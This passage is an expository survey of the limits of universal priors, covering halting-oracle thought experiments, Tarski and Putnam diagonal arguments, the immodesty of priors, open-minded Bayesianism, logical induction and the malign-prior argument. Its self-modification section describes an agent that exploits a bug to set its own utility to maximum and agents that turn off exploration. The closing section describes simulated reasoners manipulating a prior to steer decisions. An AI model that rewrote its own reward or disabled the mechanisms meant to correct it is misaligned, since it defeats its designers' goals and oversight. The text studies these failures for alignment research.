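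Genewein and colleagues describe a remedy from Pedro Ortega, in which the agent updates its weights only on how the world responds, not on its own actions. Ortega proves that such an agent's total deviation from the target behaviour is finite, but nobody has yet tested the idea experimentally. Training the agent would also require an environment or simulator in which it can act and observe the results.

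## What can a fixed universal prior never come to believe?

A dogmatic prior gives the truth a small but positive weight, so a single well-chosen action can correct it. If a hypothesis has zero weight, no exploration, teaching or training data can raise it. A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis but none to processes that no program could generate even with coin flips, and the actual world might contain such a process.

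In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai claimed that an agent maximising expected utility under a prior over Turing machines could not realise that this prior was wrong. People seem able to recognise such errors. They once had no concept of probability, then developed expected value, Bayesian updating and eventually the universal prior, and some now doubt that this prior is right. Dai suggested three possible explanations but didn't know which was correct. Almost any mind may be capable of philosophy, with utility maximisers as an odd exception; evolution may have produced the ability as a by-product; or people may just have been lucky.

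### A box that solves the halting problem

Dai had described the standard example five years earlier, in a mailing-list post called *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). The halting problem is to tell which programs eventually stop and which run forever, and Turing proved that no program can do this for every program. In Dai's story, aliens offer to sell black boxes that they claim are halting oracles, devices that can do it. Nobody may open the boxes, but scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. The AI that protects Earth from fraud still refuses to allow the sale. Its universal prior gives halting oracles zero probability, so it attributes the box's record to chance.

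The AI is right about its own prior. Suppose the scientists number all programs and ask about each in turn. If any hypothesis in the AI's class gave positive probability to the whole infinite list of correct answers, a program could compute the list from that hypothesis, which Turing's proof rules out. The hypothesis that the box is right about every program therefore has zero weight, even after a billion correct answers.

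But the AI wouldn't have to attribute the box's correct answers to chance, because its prior contains much better explanations. Anyone who knew how many of the first million programs halt could find out which ones by running them all side by side until that many had stopped, then marking the rest as running forever. A program can do the same if it contains the number of programs and the number that halt, which together take about 40 bits to write down. By the dominance inequality, the universal mixture's total loss over the million correct answers is at most about 40 bits, plus a constant for the instructions. Doubling the number of answers adds only about two bits to this bound. The agent relies on a series of computable approximations, each of which stays correct for longer than the one before. It can become very good at predicting the box while remaining certain that the box will not be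 right forever.

At one question an hour, a million answers take 114 years. An agent that had included the oracle hypothesis from the start could save at most those 40 bits plus the constant over that time.

### Trusting the box without believing in it

The aliens' customers would want to use the box's answers rather than predict them. A commenter on Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) pointed out that trusting the box is a computable strategy, so a universal predictor can learn it. Suppose the scientists run each program for a day after the box answers, and that a fifth of the programs they choose would normally stop in that time. Each time the box answers "never halts" and the program is still running a day later, the odds of "programs with this verdict don't stop" against "the verdicts are noise" rise by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the first hypothesis is 30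 bits longer than the second, it reaches even odds after about 93 such tests. After 200 tests, the odds in its favour are about 20 billion to one. The agent would then rely on the box wherever its answers mattered to something the agent could observe, and would buy one if the benefit justified the price.

It is less clear that the evidence should convince anyone that the box is an oracle. If the box answers "never halts", the scientists can't confirm this by running the program, since it might still halt later. Hal Finney's main question in *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005) was about testing, and he raised the possibility that the aliens had only found an efficient way to solve a large class of ordinary computable problems. A participant in the discussion of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* argued more generally that any finite test can be passed by a large enough finite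 computation. So people who conclude that the box is an oracle must already have given that idea some weight. They eventually favor it because, as the record grows, any approximation that still fits needs larger and larger numbers, while the description "halting oracle" stays the same length.

### What the agent loses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, defended the universal prior in a 2009 online discussion, Dai's *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. He argued that the prior is meant to forecast the universe as well as any computable method does, which doesn't require assuming that the universe is computable. A person who reasons about oracles with a computable brain is using one such method, so the universal mixture's total log loss exceeds that person's by at most a constant. This is correct because the dominance inequality holds for every string, whatever produced it.

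Dai accepted the bound for ordinary numerical forecasts but argued that it doesn't guarantee good decisions. His example uses the busy beaver number BB(n), which is the largest output that a halting Turing machine with n states can produce and grows faster than any computable function. A sequence consists of runs of 1s with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each followed by a single 0. In each round, a player can bet on 1 and receive 2^(−100) whatever the next symbol is, or bet on 0 and receive 1 if the next symbol is 0.

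A person who knows the rule soon bets on 1 every time, because the next 0 is extremely far away and nobody can compute its position. A universal agent gives some weight to simpler patterns, such as a run exactly twice as long as the previous one. This pattern takes far fewer than 100 bits to describe, so when the run reaches twice the previous length, the agent gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100) and bets on it. The agent loses only 2^(−100) with each such mistake, but it makes them in every later run, so its total shortfall grows without limit.

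The person can't compute the probabilities in this game either, but can still prove that one bet is better than the other. The person does start out knowing the rule, but in a computable environment the universal predictor's guarantee covers even rivals with inside knowledge. Dai's example shows that no similar guarantee covers decisions in an uncomputable environment. The example is artificial, and Dai offered it after Yudkowsky asked for something more natural than an adversary that simulates the predictor in order to defeat it.

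A different loss concerns facts that nobody will ever observe. In the gamma-ray discussion, the aliens sell a sheet of paper with what they claim are the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a program made of random bits halts. No program much shorter than the digits can print them. Over several generations, people verify a few of the digits, and all of these match the sheet. A universal predictor that has seen the sheet can learn to expect further matches, because "the next verified digit will match" is a simple computable rule. If the rule is 20 bits longer than coin tossing, it becomes as probable as coin tossing after 20 matches. The participant who proposed the example mistakenly thought that the predictor would still give each further digit a 50% chance of being right.

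But most of the digits will never be verified. They are still right or wrong, and a person can believe they are right. A universal mixture assigns probabilities only to observations. Some programs in it might reason about oracles and conclude that the unverified digits are right, while others might conclude the opposite. If two such programs make the same forecasts about everything the agent will observe, the odds between them will always equal their prior odds.

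### Why a wider prior leaves another gap

A designer could admit the oracle hypothesis by basing the prior on machines that can consult a halting oracle. The hypothesis then has a short description and positive weight, and a few dozen bits of evidence can make it the most probable hypothesis. But these stronger machines have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve. If the aliens come back with a box that solves it, the new prior gives zero weight to the hypothesis that the box does so. As Dai pointed out, the same thing happens with any type of computer.

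He had hoped to avoid this by basing the prior on set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. Each description of length l, in a language with n symbols, would add n^(−l) to the weight of the object it describes. This prior covers both boxes, since set theory can define both halting problems. By 2005 he had noticed that the prior excludes a device that can decide whether any statement of set theory is true.

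In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai bases the general argument on a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. The theorem applies to any language L that is rich enough for arithmetic and whose sentences each have a code number. If L contained a formula True(x) that held for exactly the codes of its true sentences, it would also contain a sentence S equivalent to the claim that True does not hold for the code of S. If S is true, True doesn't hold for its code, so S isn't true. If S is false, True does hold for its code, so S is true. Both cases are contradictory, so L contains no such formula.

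A prior based on L gives weight only to what L can describe. L cannot define truth for its own sentences, so the prior gives no weight to a device that sorts all of them into true and false. The designer can add a truth predicate for L, but the resulting richer language cannot define its own truth either, and an alien could claim to have a device for that language too.

Dai's other argument doesn't mention truth. A simplified version starts with any prior P over an infinite list of objects. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let xₙ be the first object not yet chosen for which P(xₙ) < 4^(−n). There always is one, because only finitely many objects can have a higher probability. Now define another prior by P′(xₙ) = 2^(−n). Then

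P(xₙ) / P′(xₙ) < 2^(−n)

so no positive constant c satisfies P(x) ≥ c · P′(x) for every x. P doesn't dominate P′, although anyone who can define P can define P′ in one more line. A universal mixture dominates everything in its own class only because its P′ falls outside the class. To find xₙ, one has to know that P(xₙ) is below a threshold, and approximations from below can never establish that.

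Yudkowsky questioned whether this problem was specific to Solomonoff induction, since Tarski's theorem limits every language for describing universes. Dai replied that he wanted either a method that gives some weight to a truth-deciding device for any formal language, or a principled reason to give such devices none. Yudkowsky answered that "any formal language" has to refer to some set of languages, and none of those languages contains the truth predicate for all of them combined. He is right that the problem doesn't come from using Turing machines, but this strengthens Dai's conclusion, because no choice of language would produce a prior without gaps.

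### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam had reached a similar limit in 1963 by asking how much a method could learn, without considering alien devices. His target was Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates the challenge as two conditions on a universal method:

- It eventually detects every computable pattern.
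- It is itself computable.

Putnam's diagonal sequence shows that no method can meet both, since every computable method has a computable sequence that it never learns.

Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous, weakened the second condition. Sterkenburg explains the idea with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a computable list f₁, f₂, f₃, … contained every computable function that always gives an answer. The function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list, so no such list can exist. If the list also includes programs that sometimes run forever, the contradiction disappears, because fᵢ(i) may not exist. Semimeasures avoid the contradiction in a similar way by allowing probabilities to sum to less than 1, so their class can contain a member that dominates all the others.

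However, Sterkenburg (2018) argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this strategy still succumbs to diagonalisation. The mixture ξ can be approximated from below, but a forecast is the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x), and raising the estimate of the denominator lowers the ratio. No other method can approximate the forecasts from below either. Suppose one could. We could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the approximation shows that the forecast for another 1 is above one half, writing a 0, and repeating. Each run of 1s must end, because continuing with 1s forever would give a computable sequence, which the predictor would learn. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives a probability below one half to each of its infinitely many 0s. It therefore fails to learn the sequence, which contradicts its universality.

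The forecasts are only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. Including all limit-computable predictors among the rivals doesn't help, because Putnam's original argument still works with a halting oracle in place of an ordinary computer. Sterkenburg shows that the argument also works at every higher level of computability, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

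A richer language also makes the prior harder to compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, study priors over sentences that combine arithmetic with empirical claims, such as "for every program, the box answers yes exactly when the program halts". If the prior must give every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the prior, so no program can compute it. Such a formula would also define the set of true arithmetic sentences, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem.

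Mercier and colleagues then require certainty only about what the standard axioms prove. This allows limit-computable priors, and they show that their approach can't do better. They consider such a prior as useless to finite reasoners as one that arithmetic can't define, because no one knows at any finite stage how accurate an estimate is. An agent using such a prior could give the oracle sentence positive weight, but might be wrong about which programs halt and so reject a genuine oracle.

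### Missing hypotheses and unquestioned weights

An agent can give a truth zero weight and still question whether its weights are right, as the food inspector did when five infected dishes made her suspect the test strips. The agent with the dogmatic prior gives the truth about the right lever 0.99% of its weight, so its prior leaves out nothing relevant, but its calculations include no step for checking whether 99 to 1 was a reasonable starting point.

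Widening the prior deals only with missing hypotheses. Dai's claim that the agent can't realise its prior is wrong also applies to an agent whose prior is missing no hypotheses. Such an agent could read his posts and accurately predict what philosophers will write about universal priors over the next ten years. It might also predict that a panel of experts, asked to choose a prior for it, would choose a different one. Conditioning uses these forecasts to reweight hypotheses about the philosophers and experts, but it has no step in which the experts' opinion changes the original weights. Yudkowsky's defence doesn't address this, because it concerns only how well the agent forecasts.

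Calling a prior wrong has a clear meaning when the prior gives zero weight to something true, though a Bayesian may object that it means nothing to an agent whose every judgement comes from that prior. Calling positive weights wrong requires some standard for what they should be. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai says that the wrongness seems to be an objective truth that a mind can fail to see, but he asks how anyone could check this intuition. A participant in the gamma-ray discussion was torn between an objective standard of simplicity and the view that a prior expresses how much one cares about each possible universe. If the second view is right, an agent that never questions its weights may not be missing any fact.

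If human thought is computable, Putnam's argument applies to people too, and there is some computable pattern that even an immortal human forecaster would never learn. Tarski's theorem also applies to any language people adopt. People's advantage is that they can notice a particular gap and extend their language to cover it, as Dai did when he moved from Turing machines to set theory and then found a gap there too. This doesn't settle what rule an agent should follow in adding hypotheses. A designer could write a program that carries out a series of such extensions, but that program would itself be a fixed computable method, so Putnam's construction would produce a pattern that it never learns.

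## Would an agent choose to replace its own prior, and by what rule?

An agent that can rewrite its own prior has to judge any replacement by the prior it already has. If it measures accuracy in one of the usual ways, it will expect its existing prior to be more accurate than any replacement, however bad the existing one is.

### Why a prior recommends itself

In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, the philosopher David Lewis (1971) considered how someone might choose an inductive method, a systematic rule for turning evidence into credences. The obvious choice is the method with the highest estimated accuracy, but estimating accuracy already requires an inductive method. Lewis compared this to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, where a reader has to pick one before learning which to pick. He called a method immodest if no rival has a higher estimated accuracy when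 that method is used to make the estimates.

Lewis argued that a person can keep trusting a method only if it is immodest, meaning that it rates no rival more highly than itself. Anyone who trusts a method that rates a rival more highly should switch to that rival, and should keep switching until they reach an immodest method. But bad methods can be immodest too. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to check whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

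Whether a credence is immodest depends on how we measure accuracy. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its error, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of q pays (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. An agent whose credence in rain is 0.7 therefore expects a forecast of q to cost

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

An agent with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if it keeps that credence and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.5 expects 0.25 if it stays and 0.29 if it moves to 0.7, so each agent expects a lower penalty from keeping its own credence.

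A scoring rule is strictly proper if an agent, whatever its credence, expects that credence to score better than any alternative. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, but absolute error is not. An agent with credence 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and only 0.30 if it reports 1. The usual reason for insisting on a proper rule is that a measure that rewards unfounded certainty is a poor measure of accuracy.

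Lewis asked how far immodesty would narrow the choice within a family of rules that Carnap had studied. After a sample of s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i, each rule gives the next thing a probability of

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

of belonging to that kind, where k is the number of kinds and λ measures caution. With two colours and λ = 2, one red ball raises the probability that the next is red from 1/2 to 2/3. With λ = 0, one red ball makes the agent certain that the next is red. Lewis proved that exactly one rule in the family is immodest on a given sample, under Carnap's measure of squared error. Unfortunately, if the sample is empty or uniform, that rule is λ = 0, which he thought plainly unreasonable.

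A later correction invalidated this result. Lewis's estimates had included accuracy in circumstances that the evidence already ruled out. When those circumstances are excluded, every rule in the family is immodest on any evidence. So immodesty gives an agent a reason to keep whichever of these rules it has, but it doesn't help a designer choose among them.

An immodest agent can still defer to people who know more. Suppose the agent at 0.7 thinks that a reliable forecaster will announce either 0.95, with probability two thirds, or 0.2, with probability one third. It expects a penalty of only 0.085 from adopting the announced value, so it is willing to adopt it. But this is just conditioning on the announcement, and the agent's prior already fixed how much weight the announcement would get. The same is true of learning under a hyperprior. Immodesty rules out moving to a different credence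 that the agent could already work out today.

### From forecasts to actions

Write V(π, P) for the reward that an agent with prior P expects from policy π, and π_P for the policy that P rates best. Then for any other prior Q,

V(π_P, P) ≥ V(π_Q, P)

because π_Q is one of the policies that P has already been used to compare. An agent that replaces P with Q will follow π_Q from then on, so judged by P, the swap can't bring a gain. (An updateless agent, which goes on judging policies by its original prior, has the same reason to refuse.)

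The agent with the dogmatic prior would not press a button that replaced its prior with the ordinary mixture. Pressing it would lead the agent to pull the right lever and earn 0.90 per pull, but under its present prior, the right lever is worth 0.009 and the left one 0.20. An agent with the ordinary mixture would refuse the opposite swap, because it would expect its reward to fall from 0.90 to 0.20. An observer therefore cannot judge whether a prior is good from an agent's refusal to change it.

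Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a theorem of this kind. In their model, every action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will use next. (A utility function gives a value to each history, as reward does for AIXI.) They compare three ways in which an agent might value the future:

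- A hedonistic agent values future events with whatever utility function it will have by then. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent does this and has no further reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself, and may do itself damage by accident.
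- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how the modified agent would act. It leaves the chess bug alone, because an agent with nothing to gain from winning would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original standard, at least in situations the agent actually reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem shows that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only essentially harmless changes.

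Their model holds the agent's beliefs fixed, so the theorem doesn't directly cover changes of prior. However, if a new prior affects events only through the actions it leads to, replacing the prior is another way to change policy, and the argument still applies. An agent that judged each candidate prior by the reward expected under that same prior would be the counterpart of the hedonistic agent. It would choose the most optimistic prior, such as one that assigns probability 1 to receiving a reward of 1 forever.

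Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. Thompson sampling would free the dogmatic agent after about 46,000 cycles on average, but if the agent judges modifications by expected reward, it will prefer to remove the sampling long before then. A designer who relies on exploration to correct a bad prior must also prevent the agent from turning exploration off.

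### Where the argument has gaps

The argument assumes that the agent can calculate everything its prior implies and has already thought of every relevant hypothesis. If calculation takes time, the agent may expect, by its own prior, to do better with a replacement. Suppose the exact calculation gives 0.7 for each of a batch of questions but finishes in time for only half of them, so the agent has to answer 0.5 to the rest. Its average expected penalty is 0.23. A rough rule that always answers 0.65 in time has an expected penalty of 0.2125, so the agent should prefer it. The agent switches for speed and still uses its old prior to judge the rough answers. The choice of approximation also matters in the long run, since *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence.

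An agent may also be unsure about facts that follow logically from what it already believes. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a particular large number is prime, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know the answer. The standard theory can't represent this kind of doubt because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A real agent can change its mind after an hour's thought without observing anything new, and the standard argument for immodesty doesn't provide a rule for such changes.

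Expected accuracy is an average over the agent's hypotheses. Before the food inspector thinks of contaminated test strips, the strips work in every hypothesis she averages over, so she can't use the average to work out what she loses by leaving contamination out. It also gives her no reason to reject the idea once it occurs to her.

### Making room for a new theory

Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, includes a catch-all and a rule for adding hypotheses. They follow Abner Shimony, who suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical weight, because it has no content to compare with the other hypotheses. In their vocal version, its weight is an unknown number τ, and the weight of each explicit hypothesis is multiplied by 1 − τ. The probability that the catch-all gives to the evidence is also unknown. The agent therefore can't calculate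 the probability of any hypothesis, but it can still compare two explicit hypotheses, because the unknowns cancel out of the ratio of their probabilities.

The silent version leaves the catch-all out of the calculations and makes every credence conditional on one of the explicit hypotheses being true. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid in which the agent uses the silent version for ordinary learning and brings in the catch-all only when it adds a new hypothesis.

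When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, under the hybrid she gives that hypothesis a weight as if it had been on her list from the start, then updates it on the five old test results. If all three hypotheses start with equal weight, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. This allows old evidence to support a new theory, which is otherwise puzzling for a Bayesian who has already conditioned on that evidence. Under the silent version, she chooses the new weight directly. If she started from her 90:10 prior and settled on 50% for contaminated strips after the five tests, this would be equivalent to an initial weight of about one in 31,000.

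The new weight comes from outside the framework. The inspector might base it on how often test strips are faulty, but no rule requires it. The decision to look for a new theory also comes from outside. *Bayesian Double Descent* relates this step to what the philosopher Charles Peirce called abduction, as distinct from induction.

A new hypothesis is added without checking whether the change would be an expected improvement under the old prior. The ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same, which makes the method a weak remedy for bad weights. Suppose the dogmatic agent adds a hypothesis on which the right lever is safe and gives a reward of 0.90. The odds between the threat and the ordinary mixture stay at 100 to 1, and the agent will pull the right lever only if the new hypothesis has at least about 21% of the total weight. Whoever sets the weight could give it that much, but would have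 to know already that the threat was exaggerated.

### Does an open-minded agent still find the truth?

If an ordinary Bayesian's list contains the true hypothesis, its forecasts almost surely become accurate. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that open-minded agents, which add new hypotheses over time, can lose this guarantee even after adding the true one, because false hypotheses may keep arriving forever. The guarantee survives if the number of new hypotheses is limited, because after the last one arrives the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

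Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of landing on 1, and the agent already has the correct hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a rule under which the next toss is certain to be 0, and a silent agent gives each new rule 20% of the weight. Even if its other hypotheses together give 0 the correct probability of 10%, its forecast for 0 rises to 28% each time. Most of these rules fail on their first toss, but another soon arrives, so the forecasts never settle.

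The hybrid version doesn't reliably prevent this. It makes new hypotheses share the weight of the catch-all, which must be a definite number even if nobody knows it, but applying old evidence to them retroactively undermines this protection. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million, while a rule written afterwards to fit the sequence perfectly gives it a probability of 1. If the rule starts with a thousandth of the fair coin's weight, it ends up about a thousand times as probable as the fair coin, and the agent relies on it to predict the next toss.

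Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a case in which new theories keep distorting the forecasts forever. Each new theory gets half the initial weight of the one before, but this delays the distortion by only about one toss. The later theories in this case get too much weight, whereas the philosopher John Earman had worried that they would get too little to compete with earlier ones.

Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a forward-looking agent that reserves a fixed amount of weight for new hypotheses. It treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent itself did, so the old data neither raise nor lower its weight. If successive new hypotheses take 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on of the total weight, the original hypotheses together keep at least 90%, however many are added. Adding new hypotheses therefore can't drive the true hypothesis's weight to zero.

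The paper proves that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's forecast of the next observation converges to the true probability with probability 1. It conjectures that the same holds for forecasts of the whole future, but gives no proof. The result assumes a scheme that determines which hypotheses would be added after each possible history and what weights they would get. The paper acknowledges that this assumption fits awkwardly with the idea of open-ended discovery.

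The drawback is that old evidence no longer supports new theories. In the table, the inspector starts from her 90:10 prior, gets five positive tests, and only then gives a weight of 1% to the theory that the strips are contaminated. She then tests more dishes, and all of them test positive.

| Further positive tests | Weight on contaminated strips if old tests count | Weight if they don't |
|---|---|---|
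| 0 | 99.7% | 1% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 56% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 97% |

Needing five more dishes is a small drawback compared with the protection it gives against theories that someone has tailored to the data. The drawback is much larger if the decisive evidence can't be collected again. The protection is also less necessary for an idea as simple as contaminated strips, which the inspector could easily have thought of before she saw any results.

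### Credences as market prices

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a way to assign credences to logical and mathematical sentences and improve them by further calculation. It treats each credence as the market price of a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a credence of 30%. The traders are programs that must compute each day's trades in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of daily prices that no such trader can exploit.

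Suppose each day's market includes a sentence stating that some digit of pi that nobody has calculated yet is a 7. If a contract that pays $1 when the sentence is true sells for 30 cents, but only a tenth of these sentences turn out to be true, a trader that sells one contract a day makes an average of 20 cents a day. The price has to fall towards 10 cents to prevent this exploitation. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if an efficient method can identify a pattern in logic and the prices don't come to reflect it, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market.

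The published algorithm adds traders to a pool one at a time and finds prices at which the pool as a whole can make almost no profit. The traders' bets therefore determine the new credences, and yesterday's prices can't prevent a change. However, the designer chooses a fixed order in which traders join and a fixed amount of money for each, and these choices work rather like a prior over strategies.

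A market's initial credences barely affect whether it qualifies as a logical inductor. According to a lemma in *Logical Induction*, a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Early mistakes therefore needn't permanently damage its forecasts. But a market could also have absurd prices for its first billion days and still meet the definition, much as the password machine's predictor could learn nothing for a million observations and still count as universal.

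A logical inductor handles the aliens' box better than a universal mixture does, provided that the inductor's language can describe the box. For each program, that language then has a sentence stating that the box is right about whether the program halts. A program can list these sentences, and they don't contradict the axioms of arithmetic. A theorem in *Logical Induction* therefore implies that the inductor's limiting credence that the first n sentences are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. A universal mixture gives zero probability to an infinite record of correct answers. But the inductor is computable, so Putnam's construction still yields a sequence that it never learns to predict.

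### Changing credences without certainty

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to conditioning because it requires observations to make something certain. *Radical Probabilism* (Demski, 2020) lists the assumptions behind the standard view, which together imply Bayes' rule: an observation raises some proposition to a probability of 1, it doesn't change any credence conditional on that proposition, and credences never change for any other reason. Radical probabilism, Jeffrey's alternative, still requires credences to obey the laws of probability at any one time, but it doesn't require every change to be a Bayesian update.

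Suppose the inspector glimpses a test strip in a dimly lit kitchen, and her credence that the dish is infected rises to 80%. She isn't certain of anything new that she could condition on. Jeffrey's rule takes the two credences she would have had after a clear result, 69% in a careless kitchen if the dish is infected and 8% if it is clean, and averages them:

0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 8% ≈ 57%

The 80% comes from her eyesight, whereas her prior gave infection a probability of only 2.9%. The 69% and 8% still come from her prior. Radical probabilism lets her change these as well, for example if she decides on reflection that careless kitchens are less dangerous than she had assumed.

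Some changes are still irrational. If the inspector's credence in a careless kitchen is 10% today, but she knows it will be 30% tomorrow whatever happens, a bookmaker who also knows this can buy a bet from her for 10 cents that pays $1 if the kitchen is careless, then sell it back to her tomorrow for 30 cents. To avoid such losses, her credence today has to equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

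Under radical probabilism, the old prior can rule out planned changes but not unforeseen ones. An agent that gives a threat 99% of the weight today can't coherently plan to drop it to 50% tomorrow, but it may make that change if something unexpected in its experience or reflection prompts it. Radical probabilism doesn't specify how large the change should be. Logical induction is more specific because it supplies an algorithm, but Demski notes that it departs further from the standard view, since its credences at any given time obey the laws of probability only approximately.

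Neither logical induction nor radical probabilism would necessarily get the dogmatic agent to pull the right lever. In a logical inductor's market, a bet on what happens if the agent pulls that lever pays out only if the agent pulls it. If the agent never does, no trader can make money by correcting the price, which can stay at a mistaken 99% chance of ruin forever. Under radical probabilism, the agent could decide on reflection that the threat was absurd, but it would be just as coherent if it never did.

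## Could hypotheses inside the prior manipulate the agent?

A designer gets a dogmatic prior only by choosing a strange reference machine. In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior on an ordinary machine might contain similar threats that nobody put there. Some short programs describe whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings who want to influence anyone who uses the prior. A prior is malign if such hypotheses strongly influence its predictions. The argument is informal and its numbers are guesses, but Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) reconstructs it in enough detail to examine each step.

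### From short programs to manipulated predictions

A universal prior penalises a program for its length but not its running time, so a short program can run simple laws of physics for as long as life takes to evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Programmers competing to write the shortest version need between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the 6-byte figure and adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read out, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Nobody knows whether a pattern that small could lead to intelligent life, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

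If the inhabitants discover that their universe has a short description, they can infer that their own behaviour affects the prior. For instance, the prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron would control that program's predictions. This program is long and has very little weight, but the inhabitants could look for the places that short programs are most likely to read, and write their messages there.

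They would next study other universes, by simulation or reasoning, to find out where someone consults a universal prior before an important decision and what data that person has collected. If they write out the same data, their universe becomes a hypothesis that predicts the data correctly. When the decision arrives, they write whatever forecast would push it toward the outcome they want.

A rule that predicts well and then changes is usually longer than one that keeps predicting well. For example, the rule "1 for the first million symbols, then 0 forever" has to specify when to switch. Xu replies that the manipulative program specifies only the laws of physics, a starting pattern and a readout rule, and that its inhabitants work out the rest, including when to switch.

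### Comparing the weights

The straightforward hypothesis describes our universe and picks out the camera whose data the agent is predicting. Suppose this takes L bits. Let c be the number of bits needed for the reasoners' universe, a channel they control, and the chance that they try to influence anyone. (A chance of one in a thousand counts as about 10 bits.)

The reasoners also have to choose which data stream to imitate. Suppose they choose with the same weights as the prior, but ignore every stream that doesn't feed an important decision made with a universal prior. If the remaining streams had a combined share of 2^(−a), leaving out the others multiplies the probability of each by 2^a. Participants in the debate call this the anthropic update. The manipulative hypothesis then has an effective length of c + L − a, so

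odds of manipulative to straightforward = 2^(a − c)

The length L has dropped out. The bit counts below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Invented bit counts | Straightforward | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoners' universe | – | 60 |
| A channel they control | – | 30 |
| The chance that they try | – | 10 |
| Our universe | 200 | 200 |
| The camera's location in it | 300 | 300 |
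| Saving from ignoring unimportant streams | – | −90 |
| Total | 500 | 510 |

With these numbers, the straightforward hypothesis is about a thousand times as probable as the manipulative one. If the saving were 110 bits instead of 90, the manipulative hypothesis would be about a thousand times as probable as the straightforward one. A 20-bit difference can therefore turn a nearly harmless prior into an almost entirely malign one, and nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely.

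Xu's estimates don't settle the question. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that favours a given group of reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, much less than the 128 bits for the Game of Life universe. The saving can never exceed L, because the reasoners can't do better than imitate the right stream with certainty. If L were a megabyte, there would be plenty of room for a universe of reasoners. Xu guesses that the agent's observations would contain at least a megabyte of information about its situation, but this doesn't show that L is that large, since a short program can print any amount of data.

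A larger saving in bits could come from specifying the camera's location. The straightforward hypothesis has to distinguish the camera from every other place data might come from, including the insides of stars and clouds of dust. Reasoners who want to influence decisions can ignore places where nobody decides anything. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) reduces the question to whether the reasoners' physics takes more bits to describe than our planet's location does. He finds the answer unclear.

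### Is the prior making a mistake?

Wyeth had earlier rejected the argument. He thought that a universal mixture weighs evidence correctly, so if it gives substantial weight to the possibility that simulators control its data, people should too, and this would not be an attack. He changed his mind because people know that any predictor in our universe runs on something physical within it, but a universal prior doesn't favour data streams that feed a predictor. The straightforward hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify a fact that people take for granted, while the reasoners' hypothesis needs few of those bits.

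Wyeth compares this with an argument for God. According to that argument, it seems unlikely that I would be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator who cares about beings like me made the universe, and I should do what that creator wants. Wyeth thinks Occam's razor counts against this argument, but he now believes a universal mixture would give it more weight than people should.

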